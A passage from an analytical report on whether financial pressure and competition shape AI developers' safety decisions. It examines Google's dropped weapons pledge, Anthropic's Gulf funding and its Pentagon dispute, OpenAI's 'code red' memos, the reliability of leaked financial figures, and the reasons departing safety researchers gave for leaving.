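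In a blog post, Google gave two reasons for dropping its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. It said that AI had "evolved rapidly" since 2018 (quoted in Bicheno, 2025, *If you don’t like Google’s AI principles… well, it has others*) and that democracies should lead in developing it. The first reason is true but doesn't explain why faster progress should make a weapons pledge less suitable. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) pointed to politics instead, noting that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier.

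Competition fits the dates at least as well. OpenAI and Meta had opened their models to military customers during 2024, which left Google with the strictest public rule of the three. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google an agreement worth up to $200 million. The full amount was about 0.2% of the roughly $100 billion in profit that its parent company, Alphabet, made in 2024. It is therefore hard to argue that Google needed defence revenue, though it may well have wanted it.

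### Amodei's message about Gulf money

Companies rarely admit that money changed a principle. In July 2025 WIRED obtained a message from Dario Amodei telling Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would "enrich dictators," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding*. He wrote that "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on."

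Anthropic's old position was never a formal policy. Amodei had argued that democracies should "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world," and The American Bazaar cites a CNBC report that Anthropic had turned down Saudi money. Seeking Gulf investment doesn't strictly contradict his argument, since an investor without voting power may not set any terms. But Amodei treated it as a compromise: "I really wish we weren't in this position, but we are."

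The message is much better evidence than a denial would be, because a chief executive has little reason to invent an embarrassing motive. But he was writing to employees who might object, so he may have wanted the choice to sound forced. The decision had also become politically easier, since President Trump had toured the Gulf that May and promoted large AI deals there.

Anthropic's stated reason was both financial and competitive, since it wanted the capital to keep up with rivals. Without them it would have needed far less. Another year of cash might have postponed the decision, but Anthropic would probably have faced it again if its costs kept rising. In September it announced its $13 billion round, with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund among the investors. Of the four cases, this one has the best evidence of financial pressure, but the principle Anthropic changed concerned who profits from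 AI, which is indirectly connected to the safety of its models.

### Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms

In early 2026 Anthropic kept two usage rules that a large customer wanted removed, and lost the customer. The fullest account is *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which draws on emails and sworn declarations from both sides.

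American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for military users were already looser than its commercial ones and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations, but they had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not technically enforce these limits or see how the Pentagon used its models, so the limits existed only as contract terms.

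In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of the restrictions. That concession is important evidence, as is the well-known refusal to drop the other two. A paying customer asked for looser rules during a negotiation and largely got them, and this is the sequence that most strongly suggests a commercial cause. It is still weak evidence of financial pressure, because Anthropic had just raised $13 billion.

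Anthropic gave a different reason for each rule it kept. It believed Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake. This is partly a judgment about the product, since any supplier might refuse to sell something for a job it can't do. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, an objection that would apply even if Claude worked perfectly.

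On February 24, 2026, the day Anthropic's revised safety framework took effect, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the disputed restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems, and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours, and more than ten agencies began cutting off access to Anthropic's products within days.

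### What the refusal cost

How much Anthropic sacrificed by refusing depends on what it expected to lose. The $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO* puts the company's annualised revenue in February at roughly $14 billion, so losing the agreement would have cost it about 0.7% of revenue. But by February 26, Amodei had heard Hegseth's threat, and Anthropic later told the court that the full measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even $2 billion would have been about a seventh of its annualised revenue in February.

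That estimate is probably high, since it comes from a company asking a judge for protection. Anthropic was more reassuring to customers. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the designation left the vast majority of them unaffected. Both statements could be true, since a few large contractors can account for a lot of revenue and the formal letter was narrower than Hegseth's announcement.

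At least at first, the company lost less than it feared. One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. But the court suspended the measures on March 26, and by April the government was discussing cooperation on Anthropic's new Mythos model.

How much of Anthropic's losses came from the safety rules themselves is harder to determine. Judge Rita Lin found that the government was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that the contract dispute alone would not have led to the same measures. If so, Anthropic might have lost little more than its Pentagon business had it refused more quietly, and the other losses came from speaking out. Lin's reasoning resembles the counterfactual test. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive, the government had to prove that it *would* have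 acted the same way without that motive, not merely that it *could* have. Lin relied partly on timing but also on the Pentagon's conduct. It had accepted the same restrictions for two years, and on March 4 one of its officials was still writing that a deal was "very close".

Anthropic's refusal to sign is strong evidence against the idea that it will give up any safety rule for enough money. The company could not enforce the two rules, so signing would have required no technical change, and a rival was ready to take its place. The refusal is weaker evidence about how a poorer developer would behave. Anthropic had announced a $30 billion funding round two weeks earlier and could survive the loss, whereas a company with four months of cash might have signed despite holding the same beliefs.

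### The court cases

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on August 27, 2026. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a fair process and exceeded its legal authority. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

In April, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to suspend a separate designation made under the other law, citing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25 it upheld the designation by two votes to one. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the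 majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the department considered authorised. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, had opposed Lin's decision on related grounds, arguing that the military can't safely depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses.

The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work, so the Pentagon business that Anthropic gave up in February remains lost for now. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) said the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

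### Whether the refusal helped Anthropic's business

A company that markets itself as trustworthy might profit from publicly refusing a customer. If Anthropic had expected that, its refusal would be weaker evidence that it was willing to give up money.

Early on, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's measures, with what the company called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt," and investors raised similar concerns. In October, the company still considered the dispute a threat. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that it warned of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and of customers who might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. Securities law gives companies a reason to list every conceivable risk, so the warning doesn't establish that many customers left.

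Anthropic's annualised revenue, however, more than tripled between February and late May. The dispute clearly didn't stop this growth, but that doesn't mean the dispute caused it. Demand for Anthropic's newer models is a simpler explanation, and revenue might have grown even faster without the dispute.

Anthropic's reputation may have benefited more among researchers than among customers. Employees of OpenAI and Google, whom Anthropic would like to hire, filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting the company. Still, a company seeking good publicity could have gained most of it by refusing the contract terms before Hegseth made his threat. Holding out afterwards risked billions for an uncertain gain in reputation.

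### Rule changes after a revenue shortfall

A developer that loosened a usage rule soon after missing its revenue target would be a much better example of financial pressure than any of these defence cases, but the public record contains almost no such examples.

Google comes closest to showing financial pressure, but only technically. On the day it dropped its weapons pledge, Alphabet reported quarterly cloud revenue of about $12 billion, roughly 2% less than analysts had forecast. Executives would have known the figure before they published the new principles. But cloud revenue had still grown by 30% in a year, and a company can miss a forecast without being short of money. It is hard to believe that Google would have kept the pledge if cloud revenue had met the forecast.

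The lack of clearer cases is only weak evidence that revenue shortfalls don't affect usage rules, because most revenue targets are private. A company can also relax a rule for one customer by contract without changing the public page, as Anthropic did for its military users.

OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn of 2026 is a chance to check properly for financial pressure, because the shortfall is public before any rule change that might follow it. An investigator could save copies of OpenAI's usage policies now and watch for a looser rule that opens up a paying market, with no recent move by a rival and no new evidence that the old rule was unnecessary.

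## Leaked documents, "code red" memos and anonymous sources

A leaked memo can be better evidence of motive than a press release, because its author was writing to colleagues who already knew many of the facts. The best-known leaks from AI developers are memos from chief executives telling staff to hurry.

### Code red at Google and at OpenAI

Google declared a "code red" in late 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that the chatbot could threaten the future of the company's search engine. Google was making tens of billions of dollars a year in profit at the time, so a "code red" doesn't show that a company is short of cash.

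Three years later, OpenAI was the one worried about a rival. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on November 18, 2025, and two days later The Information reported on a memo from Sam Altman to OpenAI's staff. Altman wrote that he expected a rough period and that Google's progress could "create some temporary economic headwinds for our company," as quoted in The Decoder.

On December 1 Altman sent a second memo, declaring a code red, which The Wall Street Journal obtained. He told staff to make ChatGPT faster, more reliable, more personal and able to handle more kinds of questions, and told managers to hold daily calls and temporarily move people between teams, according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*. He postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.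 He also promised a new reasoning model the following week that would beat Gemini, The Daily Upside reported.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on December 11. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled some employees who asked to delay the launch so they could improve the model.

OpenAI played down the connection between the code red and GPT-5.2. Kahn (2025) reports in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, said the model was not a direct result of the code red. Two days before the launch, chief operating officer Brad Lightcap had described a code red as something many businesses occasionally use to sharpen their focus (Fortune, 2025).

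Simo's statement is almost certainly true in one sense, since nobody builds a model like GPT-5.2 in ten days and Altman's memo described a model that was nearly ready. But it doesn't rule out that executives moved the launch forward. Tech Trenches' *When Announcements Replace Innovation*, a blog post that draws on press reports, puts the launch two to three weeks ahead of schedule. That would mean OpenAI had planned to launch between December 25 and January 1, when companies rarely release anything, so the claim is doubtful. A December launch was also normal for OpenAI. A year earlier, with no code red, it had announced new products daily for twelve days (Fortune, 2025).

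If the Journal's report is right, competition explains the release date much better than product readiness does, because some of the people working on the model thought it needed more time. However, those employees reportedly wanted to improve the model, which isn't the same as wanting more safety tests. The episode is evidence that OpenAI was in a hurry, but not that it cut its safety testing.

### The postponed advertising

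The reports that OpenAI postponed advertising seem sound. The Information and the Journal both based their accounts on the memo. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) had its own sources for the order to improve ChatGPT, but credited The Information for the advertising detail. The claim that OpenAI was already testing ads was weaker because it came from one person, and OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged working on ads, according to Reuters' *OpenAI to improve ChatGPT and delay initiatives like advertising, report says* (2025).

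Later events support both claims. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, notes that OpenAI had begun testing ads in ChatGPT before Anthropic mocked the idea in a Super Bowl campaign in February 2026. So the plan was real, and the delay lasted about ten weeks at most.

A company that urgently needed cash would be less likely to postpone a new source of revenue, so the postponement points to racing more than to an immediate need for money.

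The delay is only weak evidence for that, though, because OpenAI gave up so little. If ads were to earn $1 billion in their first year, a ten-week delay would cost about $190 million. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had revenue of $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of about −122%, which means an operating loss of roughly $7 billion. Ads could not have covered much of that loss, so even a company worried about cash might have delayed them.

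The company may also have postponed ads to protect its long-term revenue. Users who switch to Gemini stop paying for subscriptions and won't see ads later. A company with plenty of cash might also delay ads to keep those users, in which case the delay would not count as financial pressure under the counterfactual test.

Investors could have put real financial pressure on OpenAI. Xpert.Digital argued that OpenAI could sustain its losses only while investors believed in its technological lead. Altman's memo about "economic headwinds" gives this some support, since he connected Google's progress with OpenAI's finances. OpenAI completed its $122 billion round four months after the code red. If investors would fund only the leader, another year of cash might have let OpenAI give its engineers the time they wanted.

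The public evidence doesn't show that investors set any such condition. More likely, OpenAI was racing Google and would have done so even with another year of cash, although the need to impress investors may have added to the hurry.

No urgency memo from 2026 has become comparably well known. The nearest leak is in The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*, which reports that in August Greg Brockman told Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, that her time at the company was ending after only eight months. This may reflect impatience about sales, but OpenAI was still cautious enough to halt part of its work on Astra that same month.

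### Leaked finances

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's finances comes from leaks, because it has filed its S-1 only confidentially. Some leaked figures look more alarming than they are. iTiger's *Revenue Soars as Anthropic Lowers Gross Margin Forecast* repeats a leaked projection of a $21.2 billion operating loss at OpenAI, but adds that the company expected to burn less than half that amount in cash. The two can differ widely because some expenses, such as paying employees in shares, use no cash. A company with $30 billion in the bank that burned $10 billion a year would have three years left, but would seem to have only 17 months if a reader mistook a $21.2 billion annual operating loss for its cash burn.

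Anthropic's leaked accounts are more useful for judging leaks in general, because the company later filed audited figures and other official results. The leaks reached the press in several ways:

- In early 2025 two people who had viewed Anthropic's figures told The Information that it expected revenue of up to $3.7 billion that year. It had burned $5.6 billion in cash in 2024 and planned to cut that by nearly half.
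- Late that year one person with knowledge of its finances gave The Information a figure of close to $5 billion for 2025, and up to $70 billion for 2028.
- In early 2026 The Information obtained forecasts of up to $18 billion in revenue for 2026. Anthropic had also moved the date at which it expected to stop burning cash from 2027 to 2028.
- That spring The Wall Street Journal obtained materials that Anthropic had given investors, and Bloomberg verified them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $900B Valuation Bid Makes More Sense Now*. They included a forecast of the company's first quarterly operating profit.
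- In August Bloomberg saw documents with preliminary second-quarter results, as Fortune (2026) reported.
- In September a Reuters journalist, Echo Wang, reviewed the draft prospectus, according to Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*.
- In October Bloomberg published third-quarter figures, which Mowshowitz quotes. Anthropic had shown the revenue figure to investors, according to Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*.

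The table compares these figures with the filed ones, as Sacra and Parekh give them. A negative error means the leaked figure was too low. "Adjusted profit" is operating profit before stock-based pay and, in the filing, some charitable donations. The filed amounts for adjusted profit are estimates calculated from the company's revenue and adjusted profit margin.

| Leaked | Figure | Leaked amount | Filed amount | Error |
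|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 2025 revenue (forecast) | up to $3.7bn | $4.585bn | −19% |
| Late 2025 | 2025 revenue (forecast) | close to $5bn | $4.585bn | +9% |
| Early 2026 | 2026 revenue (forecast) | up to $18bn | $33.2bn in nine months | at least −46% |
| Spring 2026 | First-quarter revenue | $4.8bn | $4.731bn | +1.5% |
| Spring 2026 | Second-quarter revenue (forecast) | $10.9bn | $11.555bn | −6% |
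| Spring 2026 | Second-quarter adjusted profit (forecast) | $0.56bn | about $2.2bn | −75% |
| Aug 2026 | First-quarter revenue | $4.73bn | $4.731bn | 0% |
| Aug 2026 | Second-quarter revenue | over $11.5bn | $11.555bn | −0.5% |
| Sep 2026 | 2025 revenue | nearly $4.6bn | $4.585bn | +0.3% |
| Oct 2026 | Third-quarter revenue | $16.8bn | $16.956bn | −1% |
| Oct 2026 | Third-quarter adjusted profit | about $1.85bn | about $2.5bn | −27% |

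Leaked revenue figures for completed periods were never off by more than 1.5%. In its preview of the offering, AllMind cited no press reports and treated any number that appeared only in them as unknown. That was stricter than necessary for past revenue, but sensible for forecasts and profits.

Profits are harder to predict because they are the difference between two much larger numbers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was 6% above the leaked forecast and its costs, before stock pay and donations, were roughly 10% below. Together, these small errors made profit on that basis roughly four times the forecast. Part of the gap may arise because the investor materials treated donations differently. The forecast was still 43% below the $974 million operating profit that Anthropic reported under standard accounting rules.

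Four of the five forecasts were too low, which is surprising because companies write forecasts for investors partly to sell shares. This probably reflects Anthropic's unusual growth more than a general pattern in forecasts. OpenAI's sales in November 2026 were reportedly 20% below what it had hoped for.

The early 2026 forecast of when Anthropic would stop burning cash also looks too pessimistic. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026, partly because of the timing of customer and supplier payments. The forecast may also have counted spending on equipment, which this figure leaves out.

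An inaccurate forecast can be good evidence of motive, because managers act on what they expect. When Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, its own forecasts had it burning cash for about two more years. An investigator who looked only at the later results would underestimate how much its managers might have worried about money at the time. But the company had also just raised $30 billion, which would have reduced any such worry.

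### Mistakes in reading leaked numbers

In August 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried Bloomberg's report that Anthropic had lost almost $42 billion in 2025. That figure alone could exaggerate the company's financial trouble. According to Dina, about $34 billion of it was an accounting charge, which arose because financing that could later convert into shares had become more valuable. Investors' growing enthusiasm had therefore made the loss bigger. The operating loss was $8.06 billion, and Anthropic ended the year with $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover two and a half years of such losses.

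Journalists can also confuse annualised revenue with revenue. When Anthropic announced its confidential filing, Quartz (2026) reported its 2025 revenue as $10 billion, more than twice the true figure. Quartz most likely used annualised revenue, which had reached about $9 billion by the end of that year. GDN Online's *Anthropic revenue surges 14 fold in Q2* later gave roughly the same wrong figure.

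Leaked revenue totals for two developers may also be hard to compare because the companies count sales differently. City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up* reports that Anthropic counts some sales through cloud companies gross, while OpenAI counts certain ones net. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, a developer that reports gross records $100 of revenue and $20 of costs, while one that reports net records $80 of revenue. Both keep the same amount of money, but the first looks 25% larger. This difference could fully explain why one company's reported sales are lower, so lower sales alone don't show that it is under more financial pressure.

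Leaks also go out of date, so for an investigator interested in financial pressure, the date of a leaked draft matters as much as its authenticity. Dina reports that the draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion of infrastructure spending with six partners over a decade. Parekh puts the commitments in the public filing, four weeks later, at about $800 billion. The leak may still have been accurate. The figures for individual suppliers barely changed, with $161 billion of equipment leases tied to Broadcom in both versions, so Anthropic probably signed or added other deals in the meantime.

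### How to weigh an anonymous report

Anonymous sources are usually better evidence of what happened than of why, because their position limits what they can know. Someone who has seen a company's accounts can report its revenue correctly without knowing why managers shortened a test. Employees who asked for more time before GPT-5.2's release would know that executives refused, but perhaps not the real reason. All the leaks in the table were numbers that someone could read off a page, so their accuracy is no reason to trust a source who says that a decision "was about money."

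Two sources are better than one only if they got their information independently. Two people who have read the same spreadsheet can confirm that it exists, but both will repeat any errors in it.

It also matters whether the reporter saw a document or heard someone describe it. A reporter who has the text can quote it, and readers can sometimes check the quotation against later events. In his December memo, Altman promised a new model the following week, and OpenAI launched one on time. A forger or a careless source would have been less likely to get that right.

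It also matters who gains from a leak. Anthropic's spring figures came out while it was seeking a valuation of about $900 billion, and anyone who wanted a high price for its shares would have welcomed news of a first profit. The figures were nevertheless accurate for the first quarter and too cautious for the second. A source's interests often affect which true facts come out, so it helps to ask what the source might have kept back. For Anthropic's investor materials, part of the answer is known, because Smalera reports that the company had also warned investors that later quarters might not be profitable.

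The exact wording of a denial matters. Simo denied that GPT-5.2 was a direct result of the code red, which leaves open whether the code red affected its release date. A denial of a specific fact is stronger evidence. For example, OpenAI denied having disbanded its preparedness team, and Engadget corrected its story. A refusal to comment is almost no evidence for or against a report. Anthropic declined to comment on the August documents and the September draft, and the revenue figures in both were right.

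Finally, an investigator should trace each report to its original source. Xpert.Digital did this for Altman's November memo and found that numerous outlets had picked it up from a single article in The Information. The code red is better supported, since the Journal had the memo and Bloomberg had its own sources. But some claims in the code red story are better supported than others. The memo almost certainly exists, while the report of early ad tests came from one person and the report that employees asked for more time came from the Journal's unnamed sources.

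Two documents can also agree because their figures come from the same source. Tech & Business' *Leaked Coatue Presentation Projects Anthropic at $1.995 Trillion Valuation by 2030* describes a January 2026 presentation by the investment firm Coatue. Coatue expected Anthropic to have $18 billion in revenue in 2026 and to lose $14 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. The revenue figure matches Anthropic's own forecast from about the same time. Coatue helped lead Anthropic's funding round in February, so it had probably seen that forecast, and its presentation is not independent support for it. The projected loss now looks far too large. Anthropic's operating loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $1.26 billion, so it would have to lose nearly $13 billion in the last three months to come close.

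### How a true leak can mislead

A company chooses which numbers to show investors. Anthropic's forecast of a first profit left out stock-based pay, which is a real cost to shareholders. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* points out that companies like to quote annualised revenue because it projects their latest and fastest month over a full year. The $65 billion figure was not badly misleading, since Anthropic's third-quarter revenue multiplied by four came to about $68 billion. The same method could be badly wrong for a company whose sales are seasonal or about to fall.

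A forecast can also create financial pressure as well as describe it. If a company has told investors to expect $10.9 billion in sales in a quarter, falling short could lower its share price in the next funding round, and if the forecast has leaked, the shortfall will be widely known. Managers might then rush a release they would otherwise have left for the next quarter. An investigator with a leaked forecast should therefore look at what the company did in the last weeks of that quarter, especially if sales were running behind.

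Leaked memos pose a different problem because they are not a random sample. Suppose a company's managers write 100 memos about releases in a year, and five of them tell staff to hurry. If 40% of the urgent memos leak but only 2% of the others do, the public will see about two of each. Half of the leaked memos will then be urgent, although only 5% of all the memos were. These numbers are invented, but a "code red" memo is plainly more newsworthy than a routine update on testing.

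News of restraint also leaks, as it did when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. But a source has little reason to tell a reporter that a company ordered two more weeks of testing for a model nobody outside has heard of.

The audience for a memo also affects which motive appears in it. A chief executive who wants employees to work harder will probably talk about a rival, because competition motivates people and a shortage of money frightens them. Employees who think the company is running out of cash may start looking for other jobs, and their shares would lose value if the news got out. Memos to all staff will therefore tend to make a company look as though it is responding to competition, even when money is also a motive. This makes Altman's remark about "economic headwinds" more informative than the code red memo that followed it, although he softened the remark with the word "temporary." A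 finance chief's papers for the board would be better evidence, but few people see them, and they seldom leak.

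## Reasons given by departing staff

People who resign no longer have to please a chief executive or motivate colleagues, so they can be franker about a company than the staff who write its memos. Since 2024, several researchers have publicly explained why they left OpenAI or Anthropic. Few of them mention money, though journalists often present their exits as a conflict between safety and money.

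### What nine people said

Jan Leike, who jointly led OpenAI's research on controlling very advanced AI, resigned in May 2024. Goldman and Kahn (2024), in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, reported his complaint that safety culture had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He also wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Leike's complaint about "shiny products" may not be about money, since a company might also favour products to beat a rival or because its managers enjoy launching things.

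Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in spring 2024, thought the company was close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, but was not ready for it. He told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on the risks, and of the company's communications and lobbying teams' growing influence.

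Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024. He expected to have more impact at a non-profit, where he could publish freely, and wrote that no leading developer was ready for AGI. Some observers suspected a financial cause, because OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion on condition that it restructure its business. Brundage didn't say so, though OpenAI had offered to support his new work, which gave him a reason to be tactful. Five months later he made a blunter complaint, about honesty rather than money, when he accused the company of "rewriting history" about its early approach to safety (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

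Two more OpenAI safety researchers left around the same time. Rosie Campbell was troubled by how the culture had changed since important colleagues left, and thought she could do more from outside, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. When Steven Adler explained his exit in January 2025, he said the pace of development frightened him and argued that even a careful developer comes under pressure when others cut corners.

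Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT, is the only one of the nine who clearly named money. Futurism quotes her as writing that "AI is expensive to run, and ads can be a critical source of revenue." She objected to OpenAI's strategy because users had told ChatGPT about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and advertisers could exploit that. OpenAI had promised to keep conversations private from advertisers and not to let ads influence answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* explains that Hitzig did not trust the company to keep these promises. In her essay, she mostly predicts that advertising revenue will tempt OpenAI to break its rules. She does not report that it had already weakened a safeguard because it needed cash.

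Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned the same week. He wrote in his letter that he was proud of his work and had achieved what he hoped to there, but that the world was in peril from several connected crises, according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*. He added that "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most." Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) puts that line right after a remark about what companies do "when money is on the table." Sharma never said what the pressures were, and he saw them in himself and in society as well as in the company. He did not connect his exit with the $30 billion funding round that Anthropic announced three days later or with the safety framework it loosened that month, though an outsider could.

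Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months. He wrote that the two companies were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). But he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what it would do later: "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

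David Robinson, whose resignation from OpenAI became public on October 3, 2026, had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wrote in The Atlantic that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his view that releasing models and then fixing the problems "guarantees periodic failures." OpenAI replied that it was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (2026). The company did not address why it launches so often, which an investigator of its motives would want to know.

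The table sorts the nine people by the reasons they gave, not reasons journalists inferred. "Disagreement about risk" means the person thought the company or the industry was accepting too much danger.

| Reason | Main reason | Also mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Money | 1 (Hitzig) | 0 |
| Racing | 2 (Adler, Coxon) | 0 |
| Culture or honesty | 3 (Leike, Campbell, Robinson) | 3 (Kokotajlo, Hitzig, Sharma) |
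| Disagreement about risk | 1 (Kokotajlo) | 5 (Leike, Brundage, Adler, Coxon, Robinson) |
| Personal or career reasons | 2 (Brundage, Sharma) | 1 (Campbell) |

Some of these choices are debatable. A generous reader could count Leike's "products" and Sharma's "pressures" as references to money, which would bring the total to three of nine. Robinson's "sprints" could count as a reference to racing, but Robinson doesn't mention a rival there.

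### Whether staff would know about the money

One mention of money in nine is evidence that money rarely affects safety only if safety staff can see enough of their employer's finances to tell.

Suppose that 10% of people who leave would mention money even at a company where it had no effect on safety. The chance that exactly one of nine mentions it is 39%. Now suppose that money did affect safety decisions, and that half of those leaving noticed and said so. The chance of exactly one mention would be only 2%, so the count would be strong evidence against financial pressure. But if only 20% noticed and said so, the chance would be 30%, which is close enough to 39% that the count would be weak evidence. The assumed rates of 10%, 50% and 20% are invented, and the calculation treats the nine as independent, which they are not, since seven worked at the same company.

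The lower figure seems more realistic for most of these jobs. Robinson's team, for example, turned what the engineers knew into documents that outsiders could understand, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*. He wasn't a programmer or a data scientist, and although he is a good witness to how rushed the launches were, he may never have seen a cash forecast. Hitzig, the only one who named money, had helped shape how OpenAI priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). This is a single case, but it suggests that the others could have missed a financial motive.

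Departing staff may also describe one team as if it were the whole company. Leike knew that his own researchers were short of computing power, but he may not have known what the company would have done with a bigger budget. He joined Anthropic within two weeks of his criticism. His new employer benefited from the criticism, though that doesn't make it false.

### What people give up by leaving

A resignation is more convincing if the person gives something up by leaving. Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation." This counters the common suspicion that warnings about powerful AI are really advertising for it. Fortune (2026) also treated the sacrifice as a sign of sincerity. He still held shares in OpenAI, but he accused that company too.

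The sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but weaker evidence that he was right, since people often give up money for mistaken beliefs. His account was also partly favourable to Anthropic, because he said he saw no safety compromises. A critic who has just quit has little reason to invent that claim, so it deserves extra weight, although four months is a short time in which to see a compromise.

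Most people who leave give up less. Axios noted that researchers who resigned from Google over safety had worked there for years and had presumably received their shares. A recent OpenAI buyback of nearly $7 billion reportedly let some employees cash out more than $10 million each, and some staff reportedly saw it as a chance to leave. Someone who leaves soon after a buyback may have held the same views for a year and waited for the money, so the departure date is poor evidence of what prompted the decision.

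### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever disparaging the company or revealing that they had promised not to. Employees who refused to sign could lose equity that had already vested. Kokotajlo refused, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's net worth.

Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox on May 17, the day Leike published his criticism. Altman apologised the next day. He said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that contained such terms and carried his signature. Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the promise unless it was mutual.

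In June, nine current and former OpenAI employees publicly accused the company of recklessness and secrecy (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*). In July, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the agreements had illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators.

Anthropic had also used non-disparagement clauses in some severance agreements, though it said it had never tied them to vested equity. In July 2024 it said it was removing them from its standard agreements and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

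Silence from anyone who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore almost no evidence that they were content. Silence since then is slightly better evidence, but employees of most technology companies also sign confidentiality agreements, which remain in force. These leave a former employee fairly free to criticize the culture, but not to publish the company's cash forecast or its terms with an investor. This is another reason public statements might mention culture more often than money, whatever the real reason for leaving.

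### Whistleblower protection

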